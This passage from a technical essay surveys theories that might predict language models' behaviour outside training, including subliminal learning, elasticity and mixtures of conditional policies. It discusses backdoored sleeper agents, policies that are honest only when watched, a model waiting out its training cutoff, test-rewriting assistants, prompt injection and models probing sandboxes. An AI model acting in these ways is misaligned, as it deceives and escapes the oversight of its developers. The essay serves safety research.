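The dot product measures how similar the two gradients are. It is large if the same weights affect both outputs in the same direction, and zero if the gradients are perpendicular. The dot product is the neural tangent kernel from the section on predictable cases, calculated at the current weights.

The model with two weights, $f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, shows how further training can change an old answer. Suppose training has produced the weights $(1, 0)$, so the model gives the correct output, 1, for the input $(1, 0)$. It also outputs 1 for the input $(1, 1)$, where the developers now want 0. The smallest change to the weights that corrects this subtracts 0.5 from each, giving $(0.5, -0.5)$. The output for $(1, 0)$ then falls from 1 to 0.5, although the new data did not include that input.

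The old answer moves half as far as the new one because the dot product of $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$ is 1, while the dot product of $(1, 1)$ with itself is 2. If the developers had instead retrained the model on $(0, 1)$, the dot product with $(1, 0)$ would have been 0 and the old answer would not have changed. The loss before the update was zero in both cases, so the developers could not have used it to predict whether the old answer would change.

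For a classifier, Ren's formula also includes the gap between the predicted probabilities and the right answer, and a factor that keeps the probabilities adding up to 1. In his test on handwritten digits, one large training step on an image of a 4 also made the network more likely to call a 9 a "4", but hardly affected its answer for a 0. The ranking of which digits affected which others was fairly stable during most of training, so these effects could accumulate over many steps. They faded as the network approached convergence.

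*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) uses the idea to explain a side effect of direct preference optimization, which trains a language model to prefer one answer over another. If this training runs too long on answers from another source, even the preferred answers can become less likely. Ren and Sutherland call the cause the "squeezing effect".

A small calculation shows how it can happen. Suppose a model gives three answers probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, and training pushes down the third. If training adjusts the scores behind the probabilities directly, a step of size 1 changes them by 0.70, 0.20 and −0.90. The most probable answer's score rises the most, and the new probabilities are about 0.83, 0.14 and 0.02. The second answer has become less likely even though training pushed down only the third. If the second is the preferred answer, training also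 pushes it up, but this may not be enough to offset the drop.

Ren and Sutherland also suggest why a fine-tuned model might answer one question with a fact from the answer to another, though they call this account of hallucination hypothetical. They proposed both this account and their explanation of the problem with preference training after researchers had already observed the behaviors.

The formula predicts the effect of one small step, with an error roughly proportional to the square of the step size. But fine-tuning usually takes many steps, and the gradients can change between them. The calculation also requires the input whose output we want to predict, and anyone who has that input can run the updated model on it instead. The formula is harder to apply to text, because each token of an answer depends on the earlier ones. For this reason, *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), which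 tries to stop models from refusing harmless requests, applies the formula only to the first token.

There is some evidence that similarity helps predict emergent misalignment. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded a model's internal activations on evaluation prompts before narrow fine-tuning. These activations could be used to predict how aligned the model's answers to those prompts would be afterwards. Where the activations for training and evaluation prompts overlapped more, fine-tuning also tended to shift both sets in more similar ways. A prediction made before fine-tuning is more useful to developers than an explanation afterwards. But this method covers only prompts they already have, and fitting the predictor presumably requires alignment scores from already fine-tuned models.

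### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Gradient similarity also leads to a theorem about an effect that would be hard to guess from the training data. Cloud and colleagues reported it in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes the experiment:

1. Give a "teacher" model a trait, for example by instructing it to love cats.
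2. Collect its answers to unrelated requests, such as requests to continue a sequence of numbers.
3. Fine-tune a "student" model on those requests and answers.
4. Ask the student about animals.

The student often likes cats more than before, even though researchers filter the answers to remove references to the trait, leaving only numbers in the training data. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), students became teachers for further students. If the trait reached the first student, it weakened only slowly over the generations.

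*Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) states the theorem's two main conditions. The student must start from weights identical or sufficiently close to the teacher's, and it must take a single gradient step. The step must also be small, because the argument ignores higher-order terms.

The proof is short for a squared error. Let $\delta$ be the small difference between the teacher's weights and the starting weights. On any input $x$, the teacher's output differs from the student's by about $\nabla f(x)\cdot\delta$. A gradient step of size $\eta$ toward the teacher's output changes the student's weights by

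$$\Delta = \eta\,(\nabla f(x)\cdot\delta)\,\nabla f(x), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta\cdot\delta = \eta\,(\nabla f(x)\cdot\delta)^2 \ge 0.$$

So for any $x$, the student never moves away from the direction the teacher moved. If the teacher acquired its trait by a small gradient step on some loss, the student's step cannot raise that loss either, apart from the effect of the ignored terms.

Suppose a teacher and a student are linear models with two weights each, and both start at $(0, 0)$. Training raises the teacher's output at $(1, 1)$ by moving its weights to $(0.1, 0.1)$. Training the student to match the teacher's output of 0.1 at $(1, 0)$ then moves the student's weights to $(0.1, 0)$. The student's output at $(1, 1)$ rises from 0 to 0.1, half of the teacher's 0.2, although it was never trained on that input. But if the student had started at $(0.3, 0)$, the same training would have lowered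 its output at $(1, 1)$ from 0.3 to 0.1.

In practice, students take many steps, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that later steps remain aligned with the teacher. *Sustained Gradient Alignment* tested this with small networks that classify digits, and concluded that continued alignment helps transmit the trait.

Researchers disagree about whether transfer requires shared starting weights. Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models that started from different weights. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that shared starting weights are necessary because the teacher encodes its trait in the data almost like a random network would. But *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found transfer between base models, which have had only pretraining, that differed in starting weights, pretraining text, size and architecture. This finding doesn't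 contradict the theorem, which gives a sufficient condition for transfer, but the theorem doesn't explain it.

The mechanism is disputed too. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes that the student learns an internal direction that has the same effect as the teacher's instruction. In its experiments, the student didn't learn this direction with plain stochastic gradient descent but did with Adam, an optimizer that scales the step separately for each weight. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* reports that such optimizers aren't necessary.

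The theorem predicts that a small step won't make the student worse on the teacher's trait loss. It doesn't predict how strongly the trait will appear after a full training run, or whether it will appear at all, since the inequality allows a change of zero. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* calls it a mystery why some traits transfer and others don't. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that related traits can also become more likely, so knowing the teacher's trait isn't enough to predict what the student will pick up.

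### Do models drift back toward pretraining?

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proposes that models have a more general tendency, called elasticity, to return to the behavior they learned in pretraining when they are fine-tuned further. The paper attributes this to pretraining having used far more data than alignment training did.

Their theorem treats a language model as a way of compressing text, since a model that predicts text well can also encode it in fewer bits. Let $D_1$ be a large dataset from pretraining, $D_2$ a much smaller one from alignment training, and $D_3$ a still smaller one from later fine-tuning. Define $k = |D_1|/|D_2|$ and $l = |D_3|/|D_2|$. If $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ measure how badly the model compresses the first two datasets, then

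$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl} = \Theta\left(k\,\frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}\right),$$

where both derivatives are positive and $\Theta$ means "of the same order as". If the pretraining data are 10,000 times as large as the alignment data, the fit to the alignment data worsens roughly 10,000 times as fast. (The paper treats a higher $\gamma$ as worse, although its printed definition, a constant minus the compression rate, seems to imply the opposite.) Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs in series, where the same force stretches the weaker spring further.

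The theorem proves less than its name suggests. It predicts that the fit to the pretraining data also gets worse, only more slowly, so it doesn't show that the model returns to its pretrained behavior. It also treats the three datasets as one pool that the model compresses together, which leaves out the order of training, even though the reason to worry about later fine-tuning is that it comes last.

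The factor of $k$ also depends on the assumption that the probabilities in each dataset follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few responses are very common and most are rare. If no response appeared in more than one dataset, both code lengths would grow at the same rate under the paper's formula for pooling the datasets. Ji and colleagues call the assumed distribution the main theoretical limitation.

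They tested the account in two ways. In the first, they fine-tuned a model in three stages and saved a copy after each. They then trained later copies on the outputs of earlier ones, and earlier copies on the outputs of later ones. Training later copies on earlier outputs gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, which covered three base models and three datasets, by between 0.0002 and 0.096. This is consistent with a tendency to return to earlier behavior, but the two directions train on different texts, and the earlier copies' outputs may be easier to predict.

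In the second test, models were fine-tuned on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of good behavior, such as safe answers, and then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models trained on more good examples scored higher before the second round, but their scores then fell faster and ended lower. The decline slowed after the initial drop, which was also faster in larger models and in models with more pretraining. This surprising pattern is probably the best evidence for the account. But the second round trained the bad behavior directly, and the scores measured safety or positive sentiment, not similarity to the pretrained model.

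Elasticity predicts that the pretrained model's answer to a prompt indicates where further training will lead, which developers could use. Sleeper agents are hard to reconcile with this, because their backdoors also came from a comparatively small amount of fine-tuning and should have been easy to disturb, but some survived safety training. Gradient similarity might explain why, since safety training on prompts without the trigger may hardly change the model's response to the trigger. But someone would still have to measure that similarity, and the mixed replication results suggest that it could vary from model to model.

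### Training as a choice among policies

A model might contain several ways of behaving, with further training only changing which one it uses. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, state this idea mathematically and build language models that follow it. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$. Their idealized model mixes $N$ fixed policies:

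$$\pi(y\mid x) = w_1\,\pi_1(y\mid x) + \dots + w_N\,\pi_N(y\mid x).$$

The weights add up to 1, and each $w_i$ is proportional to $e^{\eta_i}$. Reinforcement learning adjusts only the numbers $\eta_i$. Let $r_i$ be the average reward of policy $i$ on the training prompts. If the rewards aren't all equal and the steps are infinitely small, their Proposition 2.1 establishes two results:

- The weight of every policy that earns less than the highest reward goes to zero.
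- If two policies both earn the highest reward and one starts with more weight, the ratio of its weight to the other's keeps growing.

In the proof, gradient ascent changes $\eta_i$ at the rate $w_i(r_i - \bar R)$, where $\bar R$ is the mixture's average reward. The proof then uses $v_i = e^{-\eta_i}$, which is large when a policy's weight is small. The difference between two policies' values of $v$ changes in proportion to the difference in their rewards. For an inferior policy, $v$ grows without limit, so its weight approaches zero. If two policies tie for the highest reward, the difference between their values of $v$ stays constant while both values fall. For example, if the values fall from 2 and 3 to 1 and 2, the ratio of the weights rises from 1.5 to 2.

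Barzdukas and colleagues leave open whether the leading policy eventually takes over completely. In this idealized model it does, because the sum of all the $\eta_i$ never changes. The $\eta_i$ of the inferior policies fall without limit, so the $\eta_i$ of at least one of the best policies must rise without limit. Because the differences in $v$ are constant, among the best policies only the one that started with the most weight, or several that tied for the most, can keep any share.

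Behavior outside the training prompts doesn't affect $r_i$. So if one policy is always honest and another is honest only when watched, and both earn full reward in training, their initial weights determine which one dominates after training.

To test the idea, the researchers fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small language model, to imitate two characters, Alice and Bob. The prompts were multiple-choice science questions that began with the label "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B". Alice answers correctly on A and refuses on B, while Bob does the reverse. The fine-tuning data contained 375 questions, each in all four combinations of character and label. Afterwards, the model answered as each character about half the time.

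They then applied reinforcement learning on 480 prompts, all labeled A, rewarding only correct answers. After this training, the model almost always answered as Alice. Its accuracy on A rose from 0.40 to 0.63, close to the original model's 0.65, and its accuracy on B fell from 0.40 to 0. The questions were the same under both labels, so the model had not lost the ability to answer them. Training on B instead led the model to answer as Bob and reduced its accuracy on A to 0.

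Accuracy on A did not double, even though the share of answers from Alice did. The researchers attribute this to testing the model on its most probable answer, which exaggerated small imbalances between the characters. When they sampled answers at random in a preliminary test, accuracy doubled from 0.30 to 0.60.

The pattern also appeared in several variations.

| Model and variation | Accuracy on trained distribution | Accuracy on other distribution |
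|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B, main experiment | 40.0% → 63.0% | 40.4% → 0% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 38.3% → 79.1% | 38.5% → 0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 31.4% → 65.0% | 34.5% → 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 46.4% → 91.8% | 44.3% → 0% |
| Gemma 3 1B, wrong answers instead of refusals | 40% → 65% | 40% → 15% |
| Gemma 3 4B, two kinds of question and no labels | 17.2% → 34.3% | 36.5% → 0% |
| Gemma 4 E4B, reasoning in English or Chinese instead of names | 38% → 87% | 55% → 11% |

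In the last variation, the reward depended only on the final answer. But training on B raised the share of Chinese reasoning on A from 40% to 95%, because the policy that answered correctly on B was the one that reasoned in Chinese.

Safety training could leave a sleeper agent's triggered behavior unchanged, but training these models on one distribution made their behavior on the other worse. The same thing happened in a larger version with six labels and 20 policies, each of which answered under three labels and refused under the other three. After training on A, D and F, the model answered about 60% of the questions under those labels correctly and refused all questions under the other three.

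### Retraining every year

Developers might hope to avoid such failures by regularly retraining on recent tasks. Barzdukas and colleagues tested this using prompts labeled with a year from 2024 to 2027. They fine-tuned a model on examples from three policies, each answering questions up to its cutoff year and refusing later ones. The policies with cutoffs of 2024, 2025 and 2026 supplied 80%, 15% and 5% of the examples, respectively. The researchers then trained the model on questions from 2025, followed by questions from 2026.

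| Stage | Most common policy | Its share | Accuracy on 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After fine-tuning | Cutoff 2024 | 78% | 0% |
| After training on 2025 | Cutoff 2025 | 81% | 0% |
| After training on 2026 | Cutoff 2026 | 96% | 0% |

Each round fixed the current year but not the next one. The zeros for 2027 were inevitable, because none of the three policies answers questions from that year. The first round is more informative. The policies with cutoffs of 2025 and 2026 both answer questions from 2025, so both could earn full reward, but the policy with the 2025 cutoff had supplied three times as many examples. By Proposition 2.1, its lead should grow, and it did become the dominant policy. If the policy with the 2026 cutoff had started with more weight, the same training on 2025 would probably have fixed 2026 as well.

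A model that was waiting for the end of its training could behave in a similar way. It might act aligned on tasks from before its training cutoff, and each update might change only its estimate of when that cutoff was. Barzdukas and colleagues had this possibility in mind, but they point out that their models don't plan or intend anything. They call the construction deliberately simple and artificial. Most experiments used small models, explicit labels and characters who state their names. They could relax these features one at a time but had difficulty relaxing them together. They say the results prove that such failures are possible but don't show that they are common. They recommend keeping signs of the date out of prompts where possible if the failures over time turn out to be likely.

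Given a list of the policies and their initial weights, the mixture model can predict what the trained model will do on inputs that further training never included. The researchers had this list because they wrote the policies themselves. Nobody has such a list for an ordinary language model, and it is unclear whether ordinary training leaves a model's policies as fixed as the theory assumes. A developer who retrained such a model every year might not learn that it had a cutoff until the next year's tasks arrived.

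## What would a theory of off-distribution behavior have to provide?

For an ordinary language model, a theory would have to supply what the list of policies supplied in those experiments. Statement B, about the assistant that must not deceive its operators, shows what the result might look like. Let $w$ be the weights of a trained model and φ a property, such as never giving a false report of its own work. The theory should tell developers when

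$$\Pr_{x\sim D'}\left[f_{w'}(x)\text{ violates }\varphi\right]\le\varepsilon \quad\text{for every } D'\in\mathcal S \text{ and every } w'\in\mathcal U(w).$$

Here $\mathcal S$ is a family of deployment distributions, and $\mathcal U(w)$ contains $w$ and all weights reachable from it by permitted further training. A generalization bound covers the case where $\mathcal S$ contains only the training distribution, $\mathcal U(w)$ contains only $w$, and the loss detects violations of φ.

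### Six requirements and how to fail them

The theory has to predict behavior, because an assistant that repairs a program and one that rewrites its tests can have the same loss. We can test a theory on pairs of models with nearly equal loss and known differences in behavior, such as the small Transformers trained on runs of a's and b's. The ordinary one often extended the rule to unfamiliar prompts and the adversarial one never did, so a theory that makes the same prediction for both fails.

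The theory also has to state which shifts it covers, precisely enough that two readers would agree on whether it covers a new situation before anyone runs the model. For example, it could cover "inputs longer than 50 symbols", but "situations broadly similar to training" is too vague. If it defined the covered inputs as those on which the model keeps behaving well, its guarantee would be true by definition and tell us nothing about which inputs those are.

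Since many functions fit the training data, the theory needs a rule that predicts which one the actual architecture, data and optimizer will produce. To test the rule, researchers can change one of these, write down the prediction, and then train. Changing the attention mask reversed a Transformer's answers on unseen products of two bits, so a rule that ignores the architecture must be wrong about at least one of those models. Where the outcome depends on the random seed, the rule only needs to give a probability. If it predicts that 70% of runs will learn a shortcut and only 40 out of 100 do, the result is more than six standard deviations from the prediction.

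Developers must be able to check the theory's conditions with the weights, the training data and a realistic budget. The λ in domain adaptation bounds does not meet this requirement, because measuring it takes correct answers for deployment inputs. An independent team could test a proposed check by preparing 20 models and tossing a coin for each to decide whether to plant a trigger that breaks the conditions. The developers would then use the check to identify the models with triggers. Someone who guessed would sort all 20 correctly about once in a million attempts. Success would still be incomplete evidence, because a trigger that arose in ordinary training might look different from a planted one.

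Developers who could check a model's finished weights this well would not need a selection rule for that model, but would still need one to plan the training run or to draw any conclusions about the next model.

To cover further training, the theory needs a rule limiting how much an update can change the property. The simplest rule would be that each permitted update raises the rate of violations by at most some constant. If the constant is one in a million, a thousand permitted updates raise the rate by at most 0.001, and a single one that raises it by more than one in a million refutes the rule. A harder test, drawn from the sleeper agent replications, is to predict which backdoors later training will remove, given the model, the optimizer and how the backdoor was installed.

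Finally, some properties allow no errors. If an assistant is used 100 million times a day, or 36.5 billion times a year, the violation rate per use must stay below about $2.7\times10^{-13}$ to keep the chance of even one violation in that year below 1%. Establishing this with 95% confidence would take about $1.1\times10^{13}$ tests without a violation, which is 300 years of the assistant's own traffic. A theory for these properties must either rule out violations on every input in its family or limit the damage that one violation can do. An adversary who has read the theorem can test it by searching for a counterexample.

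### How the existing theories compare

The table rates each family of theories in the settings for which researchers have proved or tested it.

| Theory | Predicts behavior | States shifts | Selection rule | Checkable | Further training | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical bounds | partly | no | no | yes | no | no |
| Domain adaptation | partly | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Sparsity | partly | yes | no | partly | no | no |
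| Aligned-PAC | yes | partly | no | partly | no | no |
| Abstention | partly | yes | no | partly | no | partly |
| Exactly solved cases | yes | yes | yes | small models only | partly | small models only |
| Singular learning theory | no | no | partly | partly | no | no |
| Learning dynamics | partly | no | partly | partly | partly | no |

Several of these ratings are debatable. Classical bounds get "partly" for behavior because a loss can count violations directly if the scorer can detect them. Abstention gets "partly" for the worst case only because the imitator that asks a human for help has a guarantee that applies to particular events.

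The exactly solved cases do best, but they concern models that nobody would deploy as an assistant. No family gets a "yes" for further training. Combining theories could fill some gaps. For example, a good selection rule might show that a model ignores a certain cue, and the sparsity theorem would then cover changes in that cue. But the combination would be valid only if the same model met the assumptions of both theories, and the known selection rules assume much simpler training than a language model gets.

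### The UK AI Security Institute's questions

AISI's learning theory agenda covers most of these requirements. For each topic, it separates established subproblems from questions it lists as having no known prior work, so it also roughly shows what is missing.

Selection is mostly established. The agenda's questions include which optimizers and architectures favor helpful over deceptive behavior, how much the outcome depends on random initialization, and whether complexity measures such as the local learning coefficient can predict sudden changes in honesty. The agenda also criticizes most explanations of failures outside the training distribution as after-the-fact stories. One of its examples is the reversal curse, where a model that has learned "A is B" often cannot infer "B is A". A quantitative theory should have been able to predict this.

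AISI treats retaining safety properties during further training as an established practical problem. It does not treat the rate of forgetting as established, and wants an analytical upper bound on it. It also knows of no prior work on the inverse problem of working out what training data would produce the properties developers want.

As a checkable condition, the agenda proposes a "deceptive-goal indicator" for reinforcement learning, a measurable statistic that would correlate with the model concealing an objective. AISI asks whether scaling laws could forecast the model size at which the indicator spikes. To validate it, researchers would need models that they know are concealing something. They currently have to build these models themselves, which raises the same problem as planted triggers. AISI also wants guarantees for agents that can run on real hardware, which Solomonoff induction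 cannot.

Several of the new questions are about the worst case. One is how large a harm a system's mistakes could cause, given an adversary's power, from a typo in a hospital discharge note to a hundredfold overdose. Another is whether a regret bound can still hold when some actions are irreversible and the true environment is not among the learner's hypotheses. Such a bound would remove a main weakness of the cautious imitator, which needs the true demonstrator to be among its hypotheses. A PAC-Bayes or compression bound on the remaining probability of a jailbreak seems less promising for the worst case, because it limits an average over some distribution of attacks, and attackers can adapt by changing that distribution.

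The agenda offers less help with describing families of shifts. Its clearest proposal concerns prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads. AISI suggests treating this as a perturbation of the prompt's features and bounding the number of malicious examples needed to reach a given error rate. It also suggests finding contexts in which a model would behave badly and using them to make the training data more like deployment, which would reduce the shift but not describe it.

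### Measuring which policy wins

Some alignment researchers prefer to measure, rather than derive, which policy a language model learns by default when several reach a similar loss. They train a model on a narrow signal and test it for some broader trait. Work on emergent misalignment is the standard example.

Researchers then change the training and test whether the default changes too. They might filter the pretraining text, train the model to keep a particular character, or use inoculation prompting, which means explicitly requesting the bad behavior during training so that the model is less likely to show it unprompted. They eventually aim to steer models toward what developers intend and away from scheming.

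This work shares the term "inductive bias" with learning theory, where it usually means something like a preference for low-degree functions. Nobody has shown how to derive a preference for or against scheming from a bias of that kind. An empirical science of generalization can study scheming directly and leave the connection to theory for later.

Its results could satisfy the selection requirement if they predicted the outcome for a new dataset or model, rather than only cataloguing past outcomes. This will probably be difficult, at least for fine-tuning on small datasets, because emergent misalignment is sensitive to minor properties of the training data.

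### Does undecidability rule out such a theory?

Rice's theorem shows that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the function it computes has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. This might seem to rule out a theory of off-distribution behavior.

An example shows how the proof works. Suppose we had a perfect checker for whether a program ever prints the customer's password. From any program $P$, we could build a program $Q$ that runs $P$ silently and then prints the password. $Q$ prints it exactly when $P$ stops, so we could use the checker to determine whether any given program eventually stops, which Alan Turing proved no algorithm can do.

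But Rice's theorem is about a checker that works for all programs. A language model with a fixed context length and a fixed output limit always stops and has finitely many possible prompts, so checking all of them would decide any question about its answers. There are far too many prompts to do this in practice, but knowledge of the model's structure can reduce the computation needed. An agent with unlimited time and external memory could run arbitrary programs, so the theorem applies to such an agent. It no longer applies if developers limit the agent's memory and running time.

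A checker can also be useful without deciding every case. It can approve some safe models and reject all others, including every unsafe one. Similarly, in research on length generalization, the training length sufficient for generalization is computable for restricted classes of programs but not in general.

In 2024, Glukhov and colleagues used Rice's theorem to show that censoring a language model's outputs is formally undecidable. Spelda and Stritecky (2025), in *Unpredictability of AI Alignment Is Not Always Bad for AI Safety*, consider this result hard to apply to real models and offer a different argument, based on the amount of computation required.

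### The cost of computing a mistake bound

Their argument uses the Littlestone dimension, which is the number of mistakes that an adversary can force on the best possible online learner when some hypothesis in the class is always right. For example, seven points on a line allow eight possible cutoffs. The adversary asks about the middle point and declares the learner's answer wrong, which leaves four cutoffs. Repeating this twice leaves two cutoffs and then one, for three mistakes in total, so the dimension is 3.

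Spelda and Stritecky treat each possible response of a language model as a hypothesis about which tokens belong in it. The best mistake bound for a learner that picks out a safe response equals the Littlestone dimension of the set of safe responses. In 2017, Manurangsi and Rubinstein proved that no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate this dimension to within a constant factor, assuming the randomized Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard conjecture. The time required grows roughly like $n^{\log n}$ in the size $n$ of the problem, which is about $10^{30}$ for $n = 1{,}000$ with logarithms to base 2. Spelda and Stritecky conclude that users who can only prompt a model, and do not know its safe responses, cannot predict before seeing its answer how many mistakes it will make.

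They think this may help safety, because attackers face the same difficulty. The advantage reverses if someone has poisoned the training data, since the attacker then knows unsafe responses that the auditors don't. The difficulty also disappears for anyone who knows the safe response. To illustrate this, they gave GPT-4o the 2017 paper and asked what follows from the hardness result. They correctly predicted that the answer would begin with a particular sentence from the paper, and the same method worked on three other models.

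The argument is much weaker against a theory for developers. A hardness theorem of this kind shows that no fast algorithm works for every set of responses, but the problem could still be easy for a particular model's set. Developers also have the weights and usually know many of the safe responses. The learner in the definition gets feedback after each token on whether it was right, which a deployed model does not. The experiments used only a few prompts about one sentence, so they cannot show how the required computation grows.

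In its research agenda, the UK's AISI asks whether a variant of Littlestone's dimension could predict resistance to jailbreaks. Even if it could, calculating it for a large model might take too much compute to meet the checkability requirement.

### The case for doing without a theory

Engineers have often made machines, such as steam boilers, safer before anyone could fully explain them. In machine learning, the linear relationship between accuracy on ordinary images and accuracy on shifted ones is useful although no theorem explains it. Forecasts of rare failures from small tests are useful too.

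A recent case gives this view some support. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz quotes a *Wall Street Journal* interview with OpenAI's head of safety systems about GPT-6.1 Astra. The model did worse than its predecessor on alignment tests and was less honest with users about what it had done. OpenAI had no theory that predicted this, but it found the problem in testing and held the model back.

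OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case that both sides can use. During limited internal use, a model trained for long tasks failed in new ways that the existing evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from the failures, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access. It concluded that the experience reinforced the value of iterative deployment, which seems fair, since the fixes worked well enough to resume use. But OpenAI could learn from the failures only because they were visible and it could still switch the model off.

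Developers also rely on experience when deciding what to train. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold in August while it gathered evidence of alignment from smaller runs. This assumes that behavior in small runs is a good guide to behavior in a large one. The assumption may be right, but it needs its own evidence because emergent misalignment tended to be more severe in larger models.

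Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, takes a broader version of this position. He writes of AI's risks that "with the right choices, we can make them very small". Mowshowitz calls this the "operational excellence" theory of alignment in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but considers even the best current practice badly inadequate for superintelligence.

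The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because all six requirements can be met without a mathematical proof. An empirical law would meet them if it had a stated scope and kept passing tests designed to refute it. Researchers can find such laws for mistakes in ordinary software, because those failures are frequent and reversible. For an agent that has a real chance to escape human control, they would have to rely on safe imitations of that situation to avoid causing the failure they want to prevent.

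### Safety cases

Developers now say they want more than a record of passed tests. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, note that safety-critical industries have historically used safety cases, the kind of argument that Buhl and colleagues sketched for debate. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, applies the idea before deployment, saying that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally the documentation would amount to a full safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". OpenAI concedes that such arguments are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

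A Chinese news report, 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes the procedure in more detail. A member of another team looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissenting report, and the training team has to respond. Any senior leader who reviews the case can veto the run. If a new problem might invalidate the case, OpenAI must be ready to pause all the affected training. After a serious incident, researchers look for the cause by removing parts of the training or resampling the model's behavior. Such experiments could produce evidence about selection, but only after an incident.

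The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the guidelines do not cover deployment, where the shift from training would matter most. Mowshowitz is unsure the guidelines would be enough but thinks fully implementing them would be a great improvement.

A safety case can partly avoid the need to predict a model's dispositions. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm, so it relies heavily on security and sandboxing during research. It trains frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. If the sandbox would hold whatever the model tried, nobody would need to predict the model's dispositions. But today's models test the sandbox, and the argument has to cover the more capable model that the training run produces. Deployment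 also gives a model access that a sandbox withholds, so the case for deployment has to rest more on the model's behavior.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. It favors basing these thresholds on perplexity, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity is $e$ raised to the average loss per token in nats, and classical generalization bounds apply to it directly. For passing the first threshold, however, OpenAI wants the criteria to focus on monitorability, meaning how reliably monitors can detect bad behavior from a model's reasoning and actions. Low perplexity does not establish monitorability. Developers would need evidence that a model they can monitor in tests will remain monitorable in use and after its next update.
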